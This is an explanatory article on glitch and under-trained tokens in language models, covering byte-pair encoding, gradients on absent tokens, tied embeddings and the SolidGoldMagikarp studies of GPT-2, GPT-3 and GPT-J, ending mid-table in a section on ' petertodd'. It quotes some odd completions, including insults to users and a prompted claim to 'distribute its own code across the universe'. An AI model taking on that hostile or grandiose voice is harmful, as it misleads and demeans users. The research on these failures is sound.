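# What odd outputs on rare tokens reveal about how language models represent rare training data

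## How a string can be in a model's vocabulary but not in its training data

In early 2023, ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", as the pseudonymous researcher janus recorded in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct*. The string, including its leading space, had its own entry in the model's vocabulary but probably almost never appeared in the text used to train it.

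A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single symbols. A second program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build that vocabulary before they train the model, often from a different collection of text, and this is the main reason a string can be in the vocabulary but not in the training data.

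*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes under-trained tokens across many models. These strings are in the vocabulary but nearly or fully missing from the training text, which makes them convenient for studying what a model learns from very little data. A glitch token makes a model behave abnormally, for example by failing to repeat it. Most, but not all, glitch tokens are under-trained. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were the first to document glitch tokens systematically. The paper gives the same explanation of the cause, that the strings were frequent enough for the tokeniser to include but too rare for the model to learn well.

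### Byte-pair encoding on a 21-word corpus

Developers usually build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which Gage published in 1994 as a compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that translation systems with a limited vocabulary could handle words outside it. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this for as many merges as the developer has chosen, and does not merge across word boundaries. GPT-2, the OpenAI model whose vocabulary contains " SolidGoldMagikarp", uses a variant that starts from bytes and keeps the space before a word as part of the word.

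In an invented corpus from a small web forum where one user posts constantly, that user's name, "mox7", occurs 10 times, "the" 6 times, "then" 3 times and "box" twice. The starting vocabulary has nine characters, not counting spaces. When two pairs are equally frequent, the algorithm here picks the one further left in the word.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
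| 1 | o + x | 12 | ox |
| 2 | m + ox | 10 | mox |
| 3 | mox + 7 | 10 | mox7 |
| 4 | t + h | 9 | th |
| 5 | th + e | 9 | the |

The username "mox7" becomes a single token after three merges, before the algorithm has assembled the word "the". Two of the five new tokens are already unused, because every "mox" in the corpus is now part of "mox7" and every "th" is part of "the". Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in their own data, where every "safeguar" had been merged into "safeguard".

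Next the developers collect text to train the model on. This time they leave out the forum, which is mostly names and numbers, and keep a million words of articles and books. "mox7" occurs in these once, in a quoted comment. The tokeniser is already finished, so the vocabulary does not change, and the model still has an entry for "mox7" but almost no text to learn it from.

Something similar happened with GPT-2's vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of its odd entries to the leaderboard of a Reddit forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers. GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model, reused the vocabulary but had their own training text, which could differ even more from the text used to build the vocabulary.

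Tokens can also be under-trained for reasons other than filtering. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three models for writing computer code and found that in one of them, StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. It attributes this to the tokeniser being fitted too closely to large code repositories. In the other two, CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most of the under-trained tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

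### From a token to a probability

Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for it when it enters the model. The model's layers transform the embeddings of all the tokens so far into a final hidden state h, another vector, from which the model predicts the next token. For that it needs a second vector per token, the unembedding u. The score of token i, its logit, is the dot product of the two:

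ℓᵢ = uᵢ · h

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text it produces after a prompt is called a completion. The temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, controls how random the choice of token is. Two tokens with logits 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

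Repeating a string therefore tests both vectors. The embedding has to carry enough information to identify the token, and the unembedding has to give that token a higher score than every other entry in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. Either vector can be poorly trained, but in different ways.

### The gradient on a token that never occurs

During training the model predicts each next token of the training text, and the loss measures how badly it did:

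L = −log pₜ

Here t is the token that actually came next. After each batch of predictions, training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, opposite to the gradient.

The loss depends only on the embeddings of tokens in the training text, so the gradient on the embedding of an absent token such as "mox7" is exactly zero at every step. The embedding keeps its random initial values unless the developers apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step. If every step removes a ten-thousandth of the vector, 10,000 steps shrink it to about 37% of its original length without changing its direction. Some training recipes exempt embeddings from weight decay, so the vector stays exactly as it was initialized.

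The unembedding has a busier time, because every token in the vocabulary competes in every softmax. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

L = −ℓₜ + log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The derivative of L with respect to the logit ℓᵢ is pᵢ − 1 for the token that came next and pᵢ for all others. The derivative of ℓᵢ with respect to uᵢ is h. Multiplying the two gives the result that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, use as their starting point:

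gradient on uᵢ = −(δᵢₜ − pᵢ) · h

where δᵢₜ is 1 if i is the token that came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, δ is always 0 and the gradient is always p·h. Each step moves u a little way in the direction of −h.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, all with unembedding (0, 0), so each has p = 0.25. Let h = (1, 2) and let the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, be 0.1. The unembeddings of "mox7" and the other two tokens that did not come next each change by −0.1 × 0.25 × (1, 2) = (−0.025, −0.05). The unembedding of the token that did come next changes by +0.1 × 0.75 × (1, 2) = (0.075, 0.15), which equals the total subtracted from the other three. If the same h occurs again, "mox7" has a logit of −0.125 and its probability has fallen from 25% to about 21.5%. The updates to "mox7" get smaller as its probability falls, but they always point in the opposite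 direction to h.

Real hidden states vary, but they have something in common on average, and training pushes the unembeddings of all tokens that never occur away from that average. These unembeddings therefore move in a similar direction, and Land and Bartolo used this pattern to build a test for finding such tokens.

Most developers train with the Adam optimiser, which takes larger steps for parameters whose gradients have been small. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the quantity that Adam divides by and found that its square is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. By that relation, a token 10,000 times rarer than another takes steps about 100 times larger for the same gradient. Rare tokens therefore move further than p·h alone suggests.

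### Tied embeddings

Some models save memory by using the same vector for a token's input embedding and its unembedding. With these tied embeddings, training moves a token's vector away from its random starting point even if the token never occurs in the data. The vector gets no gradient through the input, but the prediction loss still updates it through the unembedding. Absent tokens end up with similar vectors, so they should be harder for the model to tell apart as inputs.

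*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the output side dominates in general. The researchers trained a tied version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient over the first 1,000 steps. They also compared a fully trained tied model with an untied relative. After a linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.72 with the relative's unembeddings and 0.53 with its embeddings. To test whether the gradient imbalance caused this bias, they multiplied the input gradients by five in a new run. Similarity to the input side rose only from 0.216 to 0.222, and there was a single run per setting, so this is modest support for a causal link. For a token that never occurs in the training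 data, the output side supplies all of the gradient.

Interpreting a rare token's position in embedding space therefore depends on whether the model ties its embeddings. GPT-2 ties them. Among newer families, Lopardo and colleagues list Qwen3 as tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion, and OLMo 2 and 3 as untied at every size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied.

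### Never, a few times, often

"Under-trained" covers both tokens that never occur in the training data and tokens that occur a handful of times, but even a few occurrences make a large difference. When a token is the one to predict, training pulls its unembedding towards the current hidden state h with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. When another token is the one to predict, training pushes the unembedding away from h with strength p. If p is one in a million, a single pull is about as strong as a million pushes. After the token occurs, it also becomes part of the context for later predictions, so its embedding gets a gradient, which the embedding of an unseen token never does. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, a 2021 paper on rare-token gradients, separates the pushes by their source and finds that those from contexts where a common token comes next cause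 most of the degradation in rare embeddings.

If a token occurs a few times in training, the updates that raise its probability can balance those that lower it, at a probability near the token's true frequency, whereas the probability of a token that never occurs keeps falling. A few occurrences may still give the model a skewed picture of how the token is used. If "mox7" appears only once, next to a remark about bicycles, that remark is the model's only evidence about the token.

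A token that occurs often gets its vectors from many contexts, so the quirks of any one context have little effect, though there is no sharp threshold where this begins. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. The untied embeddings had barely changed in length since the start of training. The unembeddings and the tied vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English, so differences in exposure were still visible well above a handful of occurrences.

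Researchers can also deliberately create tokens that never occur in the training data, which gives them a clean case to study. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on tokenisers for many languages, describes adding such dummy tokens to a model with tied input and output embeddings and using their average vector as a reference for other undertrained tokens.

Even when a token is missing from the training data, its string may still appear there as other tokens. The toy tokeniser writes "mox7" as one token, but the same four characters could also reach a model as "m", "ox" and "7", which are all common in any realistic corpus. A capital letter, a hyphen or a missing space can make the tokeniser split a name differently. A model may therefore have been trained on plenty of text about a person or a game, with the name split into pieces, and have learned nothing through the single token. Writing the same string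 with a different sequence of tokens is called retokenisation, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) uses it to repair glitch tokens without changing the model's weights.

### Three readings of an odd completion

Suppose a model, asked about "mox7", writes about a Norse god. This may be a default answer. The embedding may have given the model no information, so it produced what it tends to produce when that part of the prompt is uninformative.

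Another explanation is that the model learned a real association from only a few examples. Some glitch tokens seem to fit this explanation. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* points out that a GPT-3 model linked the token " gmaxwell" with Bitcoin, and Greg Maxwell is a Bitcoin developer. The same commenter repeats another person's observation that "attRot", an obscure variable in the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, prompted output about deities and mythology. That link is much harder to explain as something the model learned from text.

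The remaining possibility is that the answer came from something other than the token's training history. The prompt may have supplied it. For example, a request for a poem about "the mighty mox7" will produce something grand whatever the name. Or the token's vector may happen to lie near those of better-trained words, so that the model treats it as one of them.

These readings make different predictions, and the way to separate them is to change one thing at a time.

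| Source of the answer | Reword the prompt | Swap in another rare token | Change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Changes to the new prompt's default | Stays much the same | Each model has its own default |
| A few real examples | The subject keeps returning | The subject disappears | Returns where the training text was similar |
| The prompt | Follows the wording | Stays, even with an ordinary invented name | Similar models answer alike |
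| Nearby vectors | Mostly persists | Changes to another unrelated word | Disappears if training starts from new random values |

The last column needs care because many models are built from the same base model, which has only been trained to predict text. Companies train a base model further to follow instructions, and the resulting instruction-tuned model inherits most of its associations from the base. Experiments by janus show this inheritance. Given a request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the opening words of an answer, the base model code-davinci-002 gave a 32% probability to "dis", the beginning of "disperse", and 33% to "dist", the beginning of "distribute". Of two models tuned from it, text-davinci-002 gave "dis" 99.99% and text-davinci-003 gave "dist" 99.84%. Each tuned model strongly favored one of the two options that the base model had rated about equally. Two tuned models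 that agree may therefore have inherited the same accident from their shared base.

Four other OpenAI base models gave each of those two beginnings a probability below 0.06%. This best fits janus's guess that the token's embedding happened to start out near the vectors for those concepts. But the base models differed in their training text as well as in their random starting values, so a stray association learned from a few examples would produce the same result.

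An easier way to check why "attRot" brings up gods is to put a dozen other rare tokens into the same prompt. If they all bring up gods, the gods are either a default or a result of the prompt, and trying an ordinary invented name in the same place will help to show which. If only "attRot" does, the next step is to examine its vector and whatever lies near it.

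## The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens in GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J

The first systematic list of glitch tokens came out of work on automatic prompt generation that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were doing in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their method starts from a desired output and adjusts the input embeddings in small steps until the model gives that output a high probability. It relies on tokens with related meanings having nearby embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes what they found when they looked at how the embeddings group together.

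### The same strings at every cluster centre

Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of random centres, assigns each token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Many of the clusters contained related words. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token closest to its centre, and they kept getting the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Although these tokens were the closest to a cluster's centre, they rarely belonged to that cluster.

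In GPT-J and GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2, the tokens lay close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the shortest vectors and so lay close to the origin, where every coordinate is zero.

In GPT-J, the average token lies 1.003 from the centroid, while " attRot" lies at 0.0618 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" at 0.0628. The GPT-2 vocabulary has an entry for every possible byte, and the 50 tokens nearest the centroid include the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web. These bytes serve as a control because no properly encoded document can contain them. Their distances run from 0.0626 to 0.0640, and 13 of the strange strings fall in the same range, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". GPT-J seems to have learned about as much from these strings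 as from bytes it could never have seen. Others on the list lie further out, such as " davidjl" at 0.068 and "reportprint" at 0.145, as expected if a few occurrences had moved them.

Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why unused tokens should end up near the centroid. In GPT-J, weight decay may explain this by pulling their embeddings towards zero, since the centroid is also near zero if the other embeddings point in many different directions. This explanation would not work for GPT2-small, whose embeddings are tied. In that model, the tokens nearest the centroid are still 1.53 away from it, compared with an average distance of 3.39 for all tokens.

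### Hubness

A token near the centroid can be nearest to many cluster centres because those centres can lie closer to the centroid than to their own members. Suppose every ordinary token lies at distance 1 from the centroid, and any two tokens in the same large cluster have a cosine similarity of 0.2, measured from the centroid. The cluster's centre then lies √0.2 ≈ 0.45 from the centroid and √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89 from each of its members, so a token at the centroid is about twice as close to the centre as the cluster's own tokens are. Such a token is closer than the members for every cluster whose internal similarity is below 0.5, so it can be nearest to many centres, although k-means assigns it to only one cluster.

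A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* called this hubness. As the number of dimensions grows, a few items, which tend to be close to the centroid, become near neighbours of a disproportionate share of the others. Another commenter thought hubness fully explained this and wasn't specific to language models. The same problem once occurred in a music search system, where a Joni Mitchell song kept turning up as similar to everything else.

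Hubness explains how Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens, but it doesn't explain why the tokens are near the centroid or why a model would fail to repeat them.

### GPT2-xl, where the tokens are on the outside

In GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, the arrangement is reversed. Common tokens such as "'re", " It" and "'m" are nearest to the centroid, at a distance of about 1.1. The glitch tokens are at the outer edge, with "rawdownload" at 3.34 and " TheNitrome" at 3.32, compared with an average of 1.84. If Rumbelow and Watkins had started with this model, they would probably not have found anything strange by looking at cluster centres.

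Nearness to the centroid therefore doesn't explain why tokens glitch. Even in GPT2-small, four of the listed glitch tokens, including "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", are among the 20 tokens furthest from the centroid. A better common factor is that, in all three models, many glitch tokens lie at almost the same distance from the centroid as the impossible bytes, whether that distance is small or large. In the two GPT-2 models, this fits the shared drift of tokens absent from training, which the test in *Fishing for Magikarp* relies on.

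The reversal also matters for a test of how well the three models can copy. GPT-2 and GPT-J are base models and often ignore a request to repeat something, so Rumbelow and Watkins showed them a pattern to continue. The prompt listed "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ended with a glitch token and an arrow. They tested 85 glitch tokens, with 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits as baselines.

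| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more informative baseline. They look at least as odd as " SolidGoldMagikarp", but the tokenizer usually splits them into several common tokens, which the model can copy one at a time. GPT-J copied all 100 nonsense strings but failed on four fifths of the glitch tokens, so the single tokens cause the failures, not unfamiliar spelling.

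GPT2-xl did much better than the far bigger GPT-J. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat, which fits all three results. A commenter suggested that GPT-J does badly because its embeddings are untied, so a rare token has two poorly trained vectors instead of one. GPT2-small has tied embeddings and did no better, but it also had more trouble with ordinary words. The test cannot separate these explanations because the three models also differ in size and training. Although the tokens lie far from the centroid in GPT2-xl, it still failed on 42 of the 85.

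### Are the clusters a product of tied embeddings?

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, objected in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that the clusters could be a by-product of GPT-2's output layer, because GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output. If so, they would not appear in GPT-3, which Nanda believed uses separate matrices.

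Nanda knew of no untied model with GPT-2's vocabulary on which to test this, but another commenter pointed out that GPT-J is one. Its glitch tokens lie at about 6% of the average distance from the centroid, compared with 45% in GPT2-small, so the clustering does not require tying. Tying also does not determine where the cluster lies, since GPT2-small and GPT2-xl both tie their embeddings but have their glitch tokens at opposite extremes.

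The objection is partly right. In GPT-2, the embedding of a token absent from the training data mainly reflects how the model avoids predicting it. In GPT-J, it probably reflects little more than the starting values and weight decay. Neither is good evidence of how the model interprets the string. GPT-3 behaved the most strangely, but OpenAI never published its embeddings, so researchers could measure only its completions.

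### Testing the whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins first tried the strings on ChatGPT, but they couldn't control its temperature and the model kept changing, so they switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They wrote twelve slightly different prompts asking it to repeat a string.

They then made a request of this kind for every token in the vocabulary, at temperature 0. A pattern-matching program discarded every token that the model repeated correctly, ignoring differences in capitals and quotation marks. They gave the remaining few thousand tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 to copy out. In the end 374 tokens were left, about 0.7% of the vocabulary.

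They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused tokens are mostly fragments that hardly ever appear alone. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics", which shows that it had learned these fragments well as parts of words.

Rumbelow and Watkins acknowledge that the two groups are not clearly separated. " Leilan", which became one of the most studied glitch tokens, was first classed as merely confused. The weird list included 天, an ordinary character meaning "sky", which ChatGPT could repeat and define without trouble.

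Small changes to a prompt could also change whether GPT-3 handled a token normally. It behaved normally with "ForgeModLoader" unless the string was in quotation marks. The user who noticed this typed each token five times in a row, separated by spaces and without quotation marks, and got sensible repetitions or definitions for most of them. But this test also put a space before every copy after the first, so the tokenizer may have split those copies into familiar pieces. "ertodd" keeps its own token after a space, and it produced the strangest results of the set.

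### What came back

The completions from davinci-instruct-beta fall into several kinds.

| Kind | Token in the prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | "StreamerBot" | "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Substitution | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |

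"StreamerBot" appears twice because the model gave different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, which should have removed all randomness. For " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This normally doesn't affect the output, because one logit is much higher than the rest. But if the top two are almost equal, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the model then picks a different token and continues from there.

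Users reported that probabilities in OpenAI's models also varied by around 1% between identical calls on ordinary prompts. The glitch tokens therefore probably didn't cause this variation but made it visible, by leaving the model with several continuations that were about equally likely. In code-davinci-002, for example, "disperse" and "distribute" were nearly tied.

The insults attracted the most attention, but they are weak evidence about the tokens. A model that cannot identify the string still has to continue a passage containing the request "repeat this back to me", and "I can't hear you" and "You're a jerk" are both plausible replies from a character in a story. GPT2-xl instead produced grand announcements, such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world."

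The clearest sign of a default is " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer". Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that it appeared in about 15% of many thousands of completions for unrelated glitch tokens. For example, the token " TheNitrome" led to the completion "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'." The models could repeat " newcom" without difficulty. "slaught", "senal" and " volunte" also recurred, but less often. None of this happened in GPT-2 or GPT-J, so it seems to be specific to GPT-3.

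All four strings look like leftovers of byte-pair encoding, similar to "mox" in the "mox7" example. Perhaps the model represented that the output should be some unusual token, but not which one. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that " newcom" has a privileged position in GPT-3's embedding space, but they could not check this without the embeddings.

Other completions depend on the specific token, which a default response would not. When davinci-instruct-beta spelled out " strutConnector", four different attempts all began with C-A-T, and three attempts at " RandomRedditorWithNo" began with S-A-N. These letters are wrong, but they were consistent across attempts at the same token and differed between the two tokens.

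Some of GPT-3's answers contained correct letters. It repeated "InstoreAndOnline" as "Institute" and "Instruction", and "TPPStreamerBot" as "TPP practition". GPT-3 receives each of these strings as a single token that doesn't include its spelling, so it must have learned something about the spelling in training to get "Inst" and "TPP" right. ChatGPT repeated only the beginning of some long tokens, stopping where a shorter glitch token began inside the string.

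In at least one case, GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a being because of the prompt's wording, and the glitch tokens contributed only some of the vocabulary. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* gave the model a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state, and asked for a sentence in which the inventor describes itself. The model wrote "I am a powerful being" and added that it could distribute its own code across the universe. After another user suggested a control, the commenter sent the same prompt without the tokens, and the answer began "I am a sentient being".

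### Usernames, dragons and wedding dresses

Rumbelow and Watkins, with much help from readers, traced most of the strings to a few sources. The best known is the leaderboard of the Reddit counting forum, r/counting, which lists SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* puts davidjl123 first, with 163,477 posts.

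Another group of tokens comes from *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game. These tokens include " Mechdragon", " Skydragon", " Dragonbound" and 龍喚士 ("dragon caller"). The token サーティワン ("thirty-one") appears to exist because the game once ran a promotion with Baskin-Robbins, the ice-cream chain whose trademark is its 31 flavours.

Other tokens come from computer logs and program code:

- About ten, including " externalToEVA" and " strutConnector", come from Kerbal Space Program, like " attRot".
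- "ForgeModLoader" and "UCHIJ" come from Minecraft logs, and "PsyNetMessage" from logs of the game Rocket League.
- "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "isSpecialOrderable" are fields in the code of online shops. One page that contained them was selling an ivory dress.
- "TPPStreamerBot" was an automatic account that copied chat messages from *Twitch Plays Pokémon*, a game that thousands of people played together online, to Reddit. Its creator turned up in the comments to explain.

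Nobody has found a source for "?????-?????-".

The tokens' origins make some of the substitutions look less random. When asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", ChatGPT answered "182". For " Smartstocks", it first answered "Followers" and, a couple of weeks later, "406". A user who tried other names from the leaderboard found that ChatGPT sometimes treated those as numbers too. On r/counting, these names appear almost exclusively next to numbers. A model trained on a little of the forum, or on a page derived from it, might well have learned that such a token is something like a number.

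This is a good clue, but not proof, that ChatGPT had some real exposure to the names. " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes from the same leaderboard but produced "distribute", not a number. The GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta answered " Smartstocks" with "Tobi", and tried to spell " TheNitromeFan" as "L-O-R-O-W-I-N". In GPT-J, " TheNitromeFan" lies among the impossible bytes. If ChatGPT learned the link to numbers from text, that text was missing from the training data of at least one other model with the same vocabulary. The argument also lacks a count of how often glitch tokens from other sources, such as the shop code, came back as numbers.

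The dragon tokens provide a similar clue. Asked to repeat 龍喚士, davinci-instruct-beta sometimes answered with " Dragonbound", a term from the same game that appears alongside "Dragon Caller" on its American website. It is hard to see how a model could link a Japanese string to that English one unless its training data included something about the game. However, the most striking completion of this kind needed a stray quotation mark in the prompt. Asked to repeat " Dragonbound", the model answered "Deity" to all twelve wordings of the request, so that association does not depend on the phrasing. " petertodd" and " Leilan" have more elaborate associations of the same sort.

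An output that seems related to a token's source can also be a coincidence. Given "ForgeModLoader", davinci-instruct-beta once answered "Hello, my name is Steve", and Steve is the default character in Minecraft. But the model also introduced itself as Steve when the prompt contained strings of "ÃÂ", which come from text-encoding errors and have no special connection to Minecraft. "SpaceEngineers" is also weak evidence, because the model produced it in response to many unrelated tokens.

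### Tokens that disappear into the sentence

Several LessWrong users tested the tokens on ChatGPT in the days before 14 February 2023, when it began to repeat them normally. One user asked it to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly, and it returned "2+5=7". It changed "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans" to "There once was a person from New Orleans". When the same user put "Mechdragon" into a Chinese passage from Sunzi's *The Art of War*, ChatGPT replaced it with 金 ("gold"), the word used there in the original.

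In these cases the rest of the sentence determined the answer. ChatGPT seems to have treated the token as little more than a placeholder and filled the gap with whatever fitted. When the user replaced the token in the sum with the word "[blank]", ChatGPT again answered 7. It handled two tokens from *Puzzle & Dragons* differently, leaving them out without putting anything in their place. For example, the prompt described a princess who "went on 龍契士 with her friend", and ChatGPT wrote that she "went on with her friend".

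When a model fails to register a word in a question, its answer can look self-aware. A user asked ChatGPT in Japanese who ゼウス (Zeus) is, and it replied that it was ChatGPT. Without the name, the Japanese question is "Who is?", which a listener would take to mean "Who are you?" On another attempt, ChatGPT answered that Hera was the god of water and titled the conversation after Poseidon, so it had picked up some connection to Greek gods even though it had not recognized the name.

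Another experiment shows that ChatGPT lacks information about the token rather than about the letters in it. Users added different beginnings to "ertodd". ChatGPT shortened " qwertyertodd" to "qwerty" but repeated " repeatertodd" in full. The tokeniser keeps "ertodd" as a single token in the first string but splits the end of the second into "ater", "t" and "odd". In all nine examples for which the users listed the tokens, ChatGPT left out the ending when it contained a glitch token, and only then.

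### Were the tokens really absent from the training data?

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a partial explanation, that many of the tokens were involved very little in training. The pseudonymous Lao Mein disputed this in two posts from September 2024. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* calls it unlikely that most glitch tokens were excluded from the training data, and *Glitch Token Catalog* gives counts.

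Lao Mein counted how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contained each token. OpenWebText is a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

| Token | Files containing it |
|---|---|
| ".[" | 20,604 |
| "ーン" | 635 |
| "cffff" | 156 |
| "TextColor" | 97 |
| " practition" | 13 |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 |
| "EngineDebug" | 3 |
| "EStreamFrame", "assetsadobe", "?????-?????-" | 0 |

The table covers tokens whose origin was still unclear, so it is not a random sample of the full list, but it shows that the list mixes very different cases. ".[" is not rare, since it occurs in almost every file, mostly in references. " practition" is a leftover of " practitioner", and its few occurrences are mostly misspellings and broken lines. A 64-character token of repeated "ÃÂ" occurs 9,468 times, always on pages from archive.org. davinci-instruct-beta failed completely on shorter tokens of the same kind.

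*Glitch Token Catalog* therefore proposes that whether a token glitches depends on how much it helps with prediction. In a run of thousands of "ÃÂ", each one indicates only that more will follow. In the middle of an English sentence, it doesn't help with prediction, so the model does best to ignore it and use the words around it. A request to repeat the token then focuses entirely on something the model has learned to ignore. This would explain "2+5=7" and how a token can occur thousands of times and still glitch.

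The proposal is based on completions and token counts, not on measurements of what GPT-2 does with such a token internally. An embedding that never received any training could lead to the same behaviour. OpenWebText is also a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different and much larger collection. Lao Mein also found that the rarest tokens in OpenWebText overlap heavily with the glitch tokens, so the two sides are closer on the main point than they first appear. The counts rule out the simple claim that none of the glitch tokens appeared in the model's training data.

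They also found a case in which a little real data clearly shaped the output. The symbol "ⓘ" occurs in 27 of the files, mostly in one long list of mineral localities and geological publications. When Lao Mein asked GPT-2 what the symbol meant, the model gave a vague answer about geology or went back to listing geological surveys.

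## The " petertodd" and " Leilan" tokens in GPT-3

Matthew Watkins spent much of 2023 trying to find out what GPT-3 associated with two glitch tokens, " petertodd" and " Leilan". Most glitch tokens produced a wrong word or an evasive answer, but these two produced something more like characters. In poems, folktales and imaginary interviews, GPT-3 tended to write about " petertodd" as a tyrant or a demon and about " Leilan" as a kind goddess. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) describes most of the experiments, which are the fullest attempt to map a model's associations with rare tokens by prompting alone.

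The string " petertodd" probably comes from the username or website of Peter K. Todd, a Bitcoin developer. This section is about the token, and the villains in GPT-3's completions do not describe Todd and are not evidence about him.

The project began by accident when Watkins, who had been politely asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat glitch tokens, added "immediately!" to one request. At temperature 0, the model responded to " petertodd" by spelling out "nothing is fair in this world of madness!" letter by letter. The same wording produced nothing remarkable with the other glitch tokens.

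Watkins then used three versions of GPT-3: davinci, a base model; davinci-instruct-beta, a version of davinci tuned to follow instructions; and text-davinci-003, a later and much more polite instruction-following model. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-003 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, and this matters when the three models give different outputs.

### Synonyms

In the simplest method, Watkins asked the two tuned models for 25 synonyms or words that come to mind. The base model does not follow requests reliably, so Watkins gave it the unfinished sentence "Synonyms for " petertodd" include" 1,500 times at temperature 0.7 and kept the first word of each completion. The associations from davinci-instruct-beta included "xenophobe" and "bigot".

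The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the prompt was "What can you tell me about the string", davinci-instruct-beta often answered as if the string were a different word, such as "nanometre", "neutrino", "nationalism" or "midnight". Watkins calls this substitution a transposition, and saw no theme in these words beyond a preference for the letter n. When the prompt was "So what's the deal with", the most common substitutes were "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism". People usually ask what the deal is with something that annoys them, so some of the hostility may have come from the question.

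The second list also contains "antidote", "antitrust", "antithesis", "antinatalist" and "enthusiast". These words have little in common except their spelling. GPT-3 sometimes gave consistent but wrong letters for a glitch token, as it did with C-A-T for " strutConnector". It may have treated " petertodd" as a word beginning with something like "ant", and "antagonist" is one of the more common words that fit. If so, a mistake about spelling could have produced the first villain, and later prompts would have built on it.

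### Satan, Voldemort and The Master

Watkins prompted the model to name a character so that the answers could be counted. In the prompt, a user asked a helpful and friendly AI assistant which character from a given setting, such as the Bible, was most closely related to " petertodd". The prompt ended partway through the assistant's reply, just before the name. Watkins collected 250 completions per setting from davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0.7, and put similar questions to text-davinci-003.

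| Setting | Most frequent answer | Second | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
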